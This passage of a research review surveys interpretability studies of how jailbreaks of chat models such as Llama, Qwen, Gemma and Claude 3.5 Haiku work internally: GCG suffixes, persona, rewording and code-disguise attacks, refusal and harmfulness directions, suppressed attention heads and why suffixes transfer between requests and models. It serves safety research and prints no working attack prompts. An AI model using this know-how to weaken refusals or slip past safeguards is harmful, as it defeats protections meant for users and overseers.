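A hand-written jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, shows a related failure. The prompt disguises its dangerous word, so the model doesn't represent the request as harmful until it has written that word itself. By then it has started to comply and has difficulty stopping. The phrase "tell me how to make" contributes to the compliance by activating features related to recipes. The pressure to continue explains only part of this failure, because the disguise first had to prevent an immediate refusal. A GCG suffix leaves the request in plain words, so GCG attacks may not involve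 this delay in representing the request as harmful.

### Does GCG add agreement or remove refusal?

If refusal and agreement signals compete over the first word, a suffix could jailbreak the model by weakening the refusal signal or strengthening the agreement signal. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured both signals in five chat models. In Llama-2 7B, it used the late refusal and agreement heads that *JailbreakScope* also identified. It scaled the refusal signal so that its average on harmful requests is 1, and the agreement signal so that its average on harmless requests is 1.

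| Model | Agreement, harmful request alone | Agreement, with GCG | Refusal, harmless request | Refusal, with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2 13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

In Llama-2 7B, GCG raised the agreement signal from −0.02 to 0.98, almost the level of a harmless request, while the refusal signal stayed at 0.9997. The model's intermediate predictions on one GCG prompt fit this pattern. Both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the five most likely words, and "Sure" moved well ahead only in the last few layers.

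He, Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every jailbreak they tested suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. In their own results, GCG strengthened the agreement signal in all five models, but the refusal signal did not fall in Llama-2 7B and barely fell in Vicuna 7B. It fell more clearly in the other three. In Llama-3 8B it dropped from 1 to 0.85, which is about a third of the gap between harmful and harmless requests, because the signal stays above zero even on harmless ones.

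Other researchers measured a clear loss of refusal. Arditi and colleagues saw it in Qwen 1.8B, both in the refusal direction and in the attention heads that write to it. Yin, Han and Li found suppressed heads in Llama-2 7B itself, but their sample mixed GCG with other methods.

The difference may come from what each team measured. The refusal signal in *JailbreakLens* is one late head's direct contribution to the choice between two words, and that head could keep pushing the output towards "Sorry" even after earlier heads stopped contributing. The refusal direction summarises the whole residual stream, so the signal along it can also weaken when another component writes in the opposite direction. For example, if one component writes +1 along the direction and the suffix causes another to write −1, the total is zero even though the first component is as active as before. Such cancellation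 can't explain everything Arditi and colleagues saw, because some of their heads did write less.

Neither head-level measurement involved intervening on the attack, so neither shows whether the added agreement is necessary. To test that, an experimenter would have to run a successful GCG prompt, return the agreement head to its level on a plain harmful request, and see whether the model refuses. If it still complied, the high agreement signal might be a consequence of the model's decision to answer.

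### When the opening doesn't settle the answer

Some replies switch between complying and refusing after the first sentence. Ben-Tov and colleagues treated failed GCG attacks in which the model agreed and then refused as a separate group because they had enough of them. *JailbreakLens* describes the reverse, in which the model apologises, declines and then answers anyway. In one such case, an attack on Llama-2 7B found by evolutionary search, the refusal signal was strong over the first words and then faded. An agreeable opening therefore does not guarantee a harmful answer and is not always needed for one.

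Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the role of the opening by prefilling Gemma2-2B's reply with words of agreement. Many GCG suffixes still raised the success rate, compared with prefilling plus a meaningless string. Those suffixes therefore did more than produce an agreeing opening, which is all that GCG optimizes for.

They then took attacks that had succeeded, prefilled the reply with a full agreeable phrase, and used attention knockout to block the path from the suffix to the chat-template tokens. The flip rate, the share of these attacks that now failed, was above 0.6 for most suffixes, higher than for any other path they blocked. When they prefilled only a single agreeable word such as "Sure", or filler such as blank space, the flip rate was close to 1. The longer agreeable opening kept some attacks working, but most still depended on the suffix's effect at the template tokens.

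Tokens before the reply still matter once the reply is under way, probably because every later token can attend back to them. If the suffix has changed the residual stream at the template tokens, the model can use the altered information again at each new word. A patching test supports this. The team copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the patch over the first few tokens of the reply helped a little more.

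These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the first-words account, in which the suffix matters only because it changes the opening. They fit a broader version, in which refusal is largely determined at the template tokens and the first words are the earliest visible sign of it. However, these tests prefilled only a short phrase. Qi and colleagues prefilled the beginnings of actual harmful answers, and a suffix might add less with that much text in place. The knockout experiment also covers only one small model.

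*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers another reason to think that the template tokens have a special role. It inserted, partway through a reply, another copy of the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model's activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly the longer the reply had run, while activations at the reply's ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. A model deep in a harmful answer may therefore still have the information it needs to refuse but not use it as it writes.

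### Reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the first words of the output belong to the reasoning, not to the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the whole process. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal values h at one token whether it would refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal})=\sigma(w^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

Here w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability, which the team calls the refusal score.

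In poorly protected models, including versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score rose while the model processed the request and reasoned about it, then levelled off about as high as in well-protected models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning, and the model then answered the request. Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models resisted harmful requests better and showed little or no drop. When the team cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

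They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, whose output at the closing template suppressed refusal. Disabling 3% of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This intervention is stronger evidence than the score, whose meaning is uncertain because the classifier learned refusal from harmful requests and non-refusal from ordinary chat. It may therefore partly detect that the subject is harmful, and a high score during the reasoning could mean that the model recognises harm but is not preparing to refuse.

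*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also places the decisive step at this boundary, since the push towards refusal in its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models became strong only when the answer began. In both studies, many tokens of reasoning about a harmful request did not settle whether the model would refuse, and the template tokens before the answer strongly influenced the outcome. That resembles the finding for GCG in Gemma2-2B, though the causes may differ. Yin, Leong and colleagues used plain harmful requests and deceptive prompts in readable language, so their experiments don't show whether an optimised suffix would cause the same drop or lower the score earlier, during the reasoning.

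## Does the model still recognise the request as harmful when it complies?

Two early measurements of suffix attacks seem to contradict each other. In Qwen 1.8B, a successful suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, as if the model no longer recognised the request as harmful. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reports that a harmfulness signal read from Vicuna 13B's internal values still separated harmful requests from harmless ones under a suffix, even though the model had stopped refusing.

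The signal is the main direction in which 64 harmful instructions differed from the 64 harmless ones they were paired with. This direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. Adding a GCG suffix left accuracy above 90% but cut the refusal rate for harmful instructions from 99% to 16%. Accuracy also held under a hand-written jailbreak that asks for an agreeable opening, while refusals fell to 65%.

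The signal could weaken a good deal and still be higher for harmful instructions than for harmless ones, so high accuracy doesn't show that it kept its full strength. But the remaining signal could still lead to refusal. When the team amplified it with the suffix present, the model refused 83% of harmful instructions and still followed 92% of harmless ones. Adding the same amount of the signal to every instruction worked almost as well (81% and 92%). Since the added amount was the same for both kinds of instruction, the model must still have represented some difference between them.

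Arditi and colleagues note the contrast with their own result for Qwen 1.8B. Both findings can be true if a model represents the harm in a request separately from its decision to refuse, and the suffix mainly disrupts the decision. The names of the two directions don't establish this, because both teams found their direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. Either direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture.

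### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the result of such a comparison depends on the token position. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's message and at the last chat-template token. Both positions can draw on the whole message, but the models refused less often when the researchers removed the template tokens that follow it. Refusals of AdvBench requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3. Part of the decision to refuse may therefore form at the template tokens, but a prompt without them also differs from the chats in the training data, and that difference alone could weaken refusal.

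Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a signal that tracks one of these properties also tracks the other. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. They collected harmful requests that the models answered without any attack, and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about how to "sever" one's employment. At each layer, they compared the residual stream h with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for answered harmless ones:

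$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

A positive score means that the request looks more like a typical refused harmful request.

| Request | At the last token of the message | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Resembles refused harmful requests | Resembles answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Resembles answered harmless requests | Resembles refused harmful requests |

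On average, requests were grouped by harm at the end of the message and by refusal at the end of the template, but there were exceptions. Many of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered had a positive harmfulness score. Some did not, and the model may have answered those because it did not recognise the harm.

### Testing the separation by steering

To test whether the models use these signals, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the template. The two were nearly perpendicular in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make the models refuse. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

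Since the harmfulness and refusal directions can both produce a refusal, the team needed a task in which their effects would differ. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A stronger harmfulness signal should make the model answer "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should make it answer "No".

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama-3 gave similar results.

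This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't. If adding the refusal direction simply makes "No" more likely, it could hide a change in judgement, because the model already answered "No" for harmless requests. Subtracting it could also hide a change by making "Certainly" more likely. The team also added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but added the refusal direction at every token, including the template, because it had little effect on the request's tokens alone.

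Zhao and colleagues found independent support for the separation between recognising harm and refusing by training the models further on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

The harmfulness signal also varies more across categories of harm than the refusal signal does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this category's harmfulness direction flipped the model's verdict on all of the category's test requests, but subtracting the political campaigning direction flipped only 32% of them. A single averaged direction can therefore miss harm that the model represents. This resembles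 the earlier finding from sparse autoencoders that category-specific harm features feed a shared set of refusal features.

Zhao and colleagues regard their work as proof that a harmfulness signal separable from refusal exists, but they acknowledge that models could also encode harm and refusal in more interwoven ways. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### The harmfulness signal under a suffix

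A suffix doesn't change the residual stream at the request's tokens, so any harmfulness signal there remains. But the suffix can affect whether that signal reaches later positions.

Zhao and colleagues measured harm at the last token before the template, which in a GCG attack is the end of the suffix. At that token, 100% of successful GCG attacks still scored as harmful in Llama-2 and Qwen2, and 91.0% did in Llama-3. Refusal scores at the last template token were generally low. So in these models, information about harm passed through the suffix's positions but did not lead to refusal.

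The score correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of wrongly refused harmless requests as harmless, so it doesn't mark everything as harmful. But those requests had no suffix, and a score that marked every unusual prompt as harmful would do equally well on these attacks. Adding the same suffixes to harmless requests would show whether the score depends on the request or on the strange text after it.

### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that they spare

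Yin and colleagues, who traced the refusal direction back through the attention heads, looked for the same division among those heads. They scored each head by how far its output at the end of the instruction pointed in the direction that contributes to refusal. Because some heads always write longer vectors than others, the team expressed each head's average score on a set of prompts D relative to its scores on harmless ones:

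$$z_D=\frac{\text{mean score on }D-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

A value of 2 means that the head's average score is two standard deviations above its average for harmless prompts.

The team kept only the heads whose scores clearly separated harmful from harmless requests (an overlap below 0.5). They then compared each head's scores on refused requests with its scores on successful attacks built from the same requests. If these overlapped by more than half, they called the head stable. Otherwise, they called it suppressed if its average score fell under attack and strengthened if it rose.

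| Group | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened under attack | 17 | 19 |

The suppressed heads were mostly in layers 0 to 3, and the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The number of heads in each group depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3 8B had 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, and with 0.6 it had 45 and 51. The division into groups is therefore more informative than the exact counts.

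With no attack present, pushing the output of eight suppressed heads away from refusal raised Llama-3 8B's rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0%. The rate reached 99.5% when all 21 suppressed heads were altered, but only 4.0% with 21 random heads. In Llama-2 7B, it reached 81.6% with eight suppressed heads and 83.7% with all 20, compared with 10.2% for 20 random heads. The replies remained coherent and on topic, though the researchers did not run a full set of ability tests.

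Random heads are a fairly weak control, since many of them may have little to do with refusal. Altering eight of the 80 stable heads in Llama-3 8B would be a stricter test. If that also stopped refusal, the suppressed heads would be one of several sets whose disruption has this effect, and their importance in real attacks would be less certain.

Refusal also seems to depend on more heads in a larger model. In Llama-3 70B, altering eight suppressed heads raised the rate of harmful answers only from about 6% to 7%, and the rate passed 95% only when about 40 were altered. This test used 50 requests, and the heads were identified from only 40 successful attacks.

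The team broke down the contributions by token. The tokens of the original request contributed little to either the suppressed or the strengthened heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack's tokens accounted for the difference, with a median contribution of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones. The attack text therefore pushed some heads away from refusal and others towards it at the same time.

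### What the surviving activity represents

Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks weaken the components that trigger refusal, while other components still recognise the harm. The intervention supports the first claim better than the second. Even for the first, it shows only that suppressing those components is enough to stop refusal, not that real attacks rely on this. It may also have suppressed the heads more than an attack would.

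The strengthened heads are doubtful evidence that the model still recognises the request as harmful, because their extra activity under attack came from the attack text. They may respond to signs of a jailbreak, such as odd tokens or a suspicious role-play set-up, regardless of what the request is about. The stable heads are more relevant. They are 80 of the 118 heads in Llama-3 8B that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and their scores changed less under attack, though the definition of "stable" still allows a substantial change.

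The attacks reduced average activity in the later layers to about 72% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama-3 8B and 56% in Llama-2 7B. Removing the strengthened heads' contribution under attack lowered it by another 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, so most of the remaining activity must come from elsewhere. The measure ignores sign, so it counts strong activity against refusal the same as strong activity towards it. The comparison also did not include harmless requests, so it can't show how much of the activity, if any, reflects harm.

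Feed-forward layers, which the team did not study, could also produce this activity. The results may also not hold for suffixes alone, because the sample combines GCG with AutoDAN (an evolutionary search for readable prompts), PAIR (in which a second language model rewrites the request) and many-shot prompts (which place many examples of compliance before the request). Some of these attacks may preserve the harmfulness signal while others remove it.

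It is also uncertain whether the direction that Yin and colleagues traced, which they took from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B, represents refusal or harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harm and refusal directions across the layers of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, measuring harm at the end of the message and refusal at the template. The two directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated clearly only in layers 20 to 28. If Llama-3 8B is similar, a score based on layer 12 would mix the two signals, and the activity that survives an attack could mostly represent harm.

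However, a refusal signal in a late layer can also persist during an attack. In Llama-2 7B, the layer 21 head that writes apologetic words stayed almost fully active under GCG. So an attack can succeed without suppressing every component that favours refusal, regardless of its effect on the harmfulness signal.

### Attacks that hide the harm

Some jailbreaks do remove the harmfulness signal, at least before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues tested requests reworded persuasively, for example as an educational exercise for security experts. Among the successful attacks, the harmfulness score classed 41.6% as harmful in Llama-2, 65.0% in Llama-3 and 75.0% in Qwen2, and the rest as harmless.

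Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under three other attacks, mainly in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. DAN, which assigns the model an unrestricted persona, suppressed only the refusal signal. PAIR suppressed only the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both and made the prompts look much like harmless ones.

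| Attack | Change to the request | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | None; text added after it | Present in 91.0% to 100% of successes | Zhao and colleagues |
| Hand-written template | None; text added around it | Present in 100% for both Llama models, 53.5% for Qwen2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| DAN persona | Set in a persona prompt | Present | Chua and colleagues |
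| Persuasion | Reworded | Present in 41.6% to 75.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| PAIR | Reworded | Suppressed | Chua and colleagues |
| CodeAttack | Disguised as code | Suppressed | Chua and colleagues |

The chat model's internal signal that a request is harmful mostly survives when the attack leaves the harmful wording intact, but is often lost when the attack rewrites or disguises it. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which classifies the text separately from the chat model, showed a similar pattern. It detected 97.8% to 100% of the successful GCG prompts but at most 17.8% of the persuasive ones. The signal is therefore probably lost under persuasion more because the text conceals its purpose than because the attack interferes with the chat model's internals.

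The template result in Qwen2 doesn't fit this pattern, since those prompts contain the original request but almost half of them lost the signal. The position of the added text may explain this, because a template placed before the request, unlike a suffix, can change how the model represents the request's tokens. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same text placed before and after the request.

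A model can also comply without an attack because it detects harm only weakly. Among the harmful requests that the models answered without an attack, the harmfulness score classed 93.9% as harmful in Llama-2, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Some of these requests came from categories that the models often fail to refuse, and may have differed from the examples used to define harm.

*JailbreakLens* (He et al.) offers apparent evidence that the model does not always recognise the request as harmful. The researchers trained classifiers on the model's internal values at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. In roughly the first ten layers, the classifiers labelled most jailbreaks safe. In the later layers of Llama-2 7B, they still labelled CodeChameleon (which encrypts the request) and DeepInception (which places it in nested fictional scenes) safe, but labelled AutoDAN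 and PAIR harmful. The paper concludes that jailbreaks work by deceiving the model about harm.

But these classifiers may have measured refusal rather than harmfulness. When He and colleagues translated two of the three types of classifier direction into words, the safe side gave "Sure" and the harmful side gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The position is also close to where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, not harm. The early-layer results are less reliable because the classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from around layer 10.

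If the PAIR result measures refusal, it agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding of an active refusal signal under the same attack, but not with their broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply. In the PAIR example that He and colleagues examined, refusal words also remained the most likely opening through to the last layer. Some PAIR attacks may therefore succeed after the model has started to decline.

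### Recognition during the reply

A model that fails to detect the harm in a disguised request may still detect it in its own answer. Chua and colleagues tested this using the first 32 tokens of replies. They calculated a new harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a new refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. In replies to DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals were about as strong as for ordinary harmful requests. In replies to CodeAttack prompts, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless prompts.

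The team concludes that the refusal signal returns too late to redirect the reply. But the harmfulness signal could just reflect the dangerous subject matter of what the model has just written, which the model could register without having understood the request. The team also measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, so a brief rise would look like a full recovery.

Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it, but that analysis tracked only the refusal direction, and only up to the end of the prompt. Under GCG the harmfulness signal usually persists until the reply begins, so it would be more useful to measure whether the refusal signal returns once a harmful answer has begun. If it does, the model would have the information it needs to stop, and the remaining problem would be to explain why it continues.

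## Why do some suffixes work on many requests and on other models?

GCG optimises a suffix for particular requests on a particular model, but some suffixes also work on other requests and other models. Zou and colleagues looked for suffixes that would work with any request, and reported that theirs also transferred to models not used in the search. These two kinds of transfer need separate explanations. A suffix that works on many requests depends on something those requests have in common inside one model. To work on a second model, the suffix must depend on something both models share, even though their weights differ and they may split text into different tokens.

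### Other requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as its success rate across their 741 harmful instructions. Suffixes they optimised on a single request worked on average for 11.2% of the instructions on Gemma2-2B, 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These averages come from 30 suffixes per model, and individual suffixes varied widely. In the much larger collection for Gemma2-2B, most suffixes worked for more than 2% of instructions, and the strongest worked for 20% to 60%.

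Each of these suffixes was optimised on only one request, so its success on others was a by-product of the search. For Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, some of them still worked on more requests than a suffix optimised on ten requests at once, but for Gemma2 none did.

How well a suffix works seems to depend little on the subject of the request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimised suffixes on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on 25 others and on four more benchmarks, including one about hate speech. They report detailed results for four models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning without preference training. In all four, the suffixes had a larger effect on the unseen AdvBench requests than on those used in the search. They also worked well on hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not covered. The requests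 in all the benchmarks were similar in length, so the suffixes might work less well after longer ones.

### Universality and hijacking

Suffixes that supply more of the attention output at the chat-template tokens tend to work on more requests. To measure this, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score over 30 harmful instructions and called the result its hijacking strength. They then ranked the suffixes by hijacking strength and by universality, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

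$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_s$ is the difference between a suffix's two ranks and n is the number of suffixes. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, it was 0.55 across 350 suffixes (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes (interval 0.46 to 0.74). In Gemma2, hijacking in the first and last layers was unrelated to universality.

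A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Hijacking strength accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality ranking (0.55² ≈ 0.30). If the two measures follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, the stronger hijacker of two randomly chosen suffixes is also the more universal one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The interval may be too narrow, because many suffixes in the collection came from intermediate steps of the same searches and so provide less evidence than independent suffixes would.

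Hijacking strength seems to be a property of the suffix, whether or not a given attack works. The trend persisted when the team measured hijacking only in attacks that the model had refused, and even when they measured it on a single random instruction. This suggests that hijacking is not just a consequence of success, as it could be if a model that is about to comply attends differently.

The most universal suffixes in Gemma2 all had exceptionally high hijacking strength. This is consistent with hijacking being necessary but not sufficient for wide success, because a suffix can dominate the attention output and still contribute the wrong content. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship when they measured each suffix's contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. Universal suffixes therefore seem to have a strong effect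 on the model and to push it in a common direction.

The correlations also compare suffixes within one model, so they can't explain why the average suffix worked on 35% of instructions in Qwen2.5 but 2% in Llama-3.1.

### Three measures of carry-over

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* measures the direction of the push more directly. Its experiments used 100 suffixes optimised on each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. Each suffix was tested on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. A language model graded the replies, and a human who checked 2,000 of them agreed with 98.65% of its verdicts.

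The analysis relates success to three quantities. Let $a_i$ be the residual stream at the end of request i, $a_{ij}$ the same after adding suffix j, and r the refusal direction. Then

$$\text{refusal connectivity}=\langle a_i,r\rangle,$$

$$\text{suffix push}=\langle a_i,r\rangle-\langle a_{ij},r\rangle,$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift}=\lVert a_{ij}^{\perp}-a_i^{\perp}\rVert .$$

The symbol ⊥ marks the part of a vector at right angles to r. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request alone points towards refusal. Suffix push measures how far the suffix moves the residual stream back along r, and orthogonal shift measures how far it moves the stream at right angles to r. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and r is (1, 0). If a request gives (5, 1) and adding a suffix changes this to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

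A logistic regression estimated the effect of each quantity with the others held constant. It also included the similarity in meaning between the tested request and the request the suffix was optimised on. A coefficient of $b$ means that raising a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Similarity in meaning |
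|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.46 | 3.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.83 | 3.45 | −0.78 | −0.05 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.47 | 3.62 | −0.28 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.26 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Suffix push had a large positive effect on jailbreak success in every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the regression gives a typical pair about a 3% chance of success, and increasing the push by one standard deviation raises this to about 39%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase raises the chance only from about 0.14% to 0.4%, so even a strong push rarely succeeds. Requests closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak in the other three models, especially Vicuna.

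The result for orthogonal shift is less stable. When the study analysed each quantity separately, a larger orthogonal shift went with more success in all four models. In the joint regression, this relationship reversed for Vicuna and Llama-2. The difference may arise because the separate analysis used only 100 suffixes for each of those two models. Suffixes that produce a strong push also tend to change the stream in other ways, so orthogonal shift could correlate with success in the separate analysis only because it accompanies a strong push.

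Similarity in meaning added almost nothing to the prediction. The other three quantities and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in Qwen2.5, 59% in Llama-2, about 50% in Vicuna and 19% in Llama-3.2, and adding similarity raised these shares by less than two percentage points. This agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that suffixes carried over to unfamiliar subjects. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

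Adding a separate baseline for each request and each suffix raised the share that the regression explained in Llama-3.2 from about 20% to 66%. Some requests are therefore easier to jailbreak, and some suffixes more effective, for reasons that the measured quantities don't capture.

The strong effect of suffix push is also partly expected. The refusal direction is defined as one that controls refusal, so a suffix that moves the residual stream away from it should usually produce fewer refusals. The result shows that transfer to other requests involves the same refusal signal as the original attack, but it doesn't explain how a suffix pushes on requests it wasn't optimised on. Attention hijacking may explain this, since a suffix that supplies most of the attention output would have a similar effect whatever the request.

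The team had Vicuna reword the requests to test whether a change in refusal connectivity predicted a change in the suffixes' success. The correlation was negative, as expected, but weak, at −0.08 in Qwen2.5 and −0.18 in Llama-3.2.

### Other models

Early results on transfer between models seemed to conflict. Zou and colleagues reported notable transfer to models whose weights they could not see, and many readers took this to mean that a suffix found on one model would work on most others. Meade and colleagues tested that idea on 13 open models. They optimised suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had produced the original transferable suffixes, and counted only the increase in harmful answers compared with using no suffix.

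Some of these suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On average they had no effect on Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B or Starling-7B-β, all of which had gone through preference training for safety. Suffixes optimised on preference-trained models didn't transfer consistently either. Those from Llama-2 7B failed on Llama-2 13B, and vice versa.

Many of these suffixes were weak even on the models they were optimised on. Those optimised on Llama-2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama-2 models together produced no harmful answers from either. Each search stopped after at most 24 hours, and a longer one might have found stronger suffixes. Suffixes that barely work on their own model provide little evidence about whether successful ones would transfer.

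Meade and colleagues regard their results as compatible with the 2023 paper. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they accept that suffixes that break preference-trained models may exist. They object to the claim that most GCG searches find transferable suffixes and that these work on most other models.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In the study of 10,000 suffixes per model, suffixes optimised on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. The pushes that predicted success within Qwen also predicted the success of suffixes from Llama, with a coefficient of 1.34. From Qwen to Llama, too few attacks succeeded for any of the three quantities to show a significant effect. How easily the target model can be jailbroken may therefore matter as much as what the two models share.

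### Shared representations

Two models might be vulnerable to the same jailbreak because they represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. Writing G for the full set of these neighbour pairs, the similarity of models A and B is

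$$m(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}.$$

If the two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The prompts are harmless, so the score should not simply reflect whether both models refuse the same requests.

The team gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. They then tested how well a jailbreak's average score over the ten replies on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on another. Prediction was better for more similar models. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

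Similar models often come from the same developer, so they may also share training data and methods of teaching refusal. To separate similarity from these other causes, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another from a different family, using only the second model's answers to harmless prompts. Similarity rose most when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. This held for the fixed collection of jailbreaks in all three pairs tested, and also for new suffixes optimised with GCG.

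This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations that models share, and are not merely cases that safety training failed to cover. But the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Imitation also teaches a model to open and phrase its answers like the other model, and GCG works by making a particular opening likely. Suffixes optimised on the imitating model might therefore transfer better even if similar internal representations played no part.

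The result suggests why the first transferable suffixes came from Vicuna. Its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it already imitated an OpenAI model when researchers used it to attack GPT-3.5-Turbo. Outsiders can't check this explanation by comparing the two models' internals, and Meade and colleagues note that closed models may have hidden filters or patches against known suffixes. Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections transferred better within the Qwen family, which fits the same pattern.

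## Does the weakness come from the network's design or from its training?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in shared representations. If they are right, that flaw could come from the network's design or from its training. Researchers have argued over a similar question about image classifiers since 2014. Every safety-tuned chat model will have some form of the weakness if it comes from the way networks compute, but different data or a different training method might remove it if it comes from training.

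### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blame the near-linear behaviour of networks with many inputs. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every input in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then changes by

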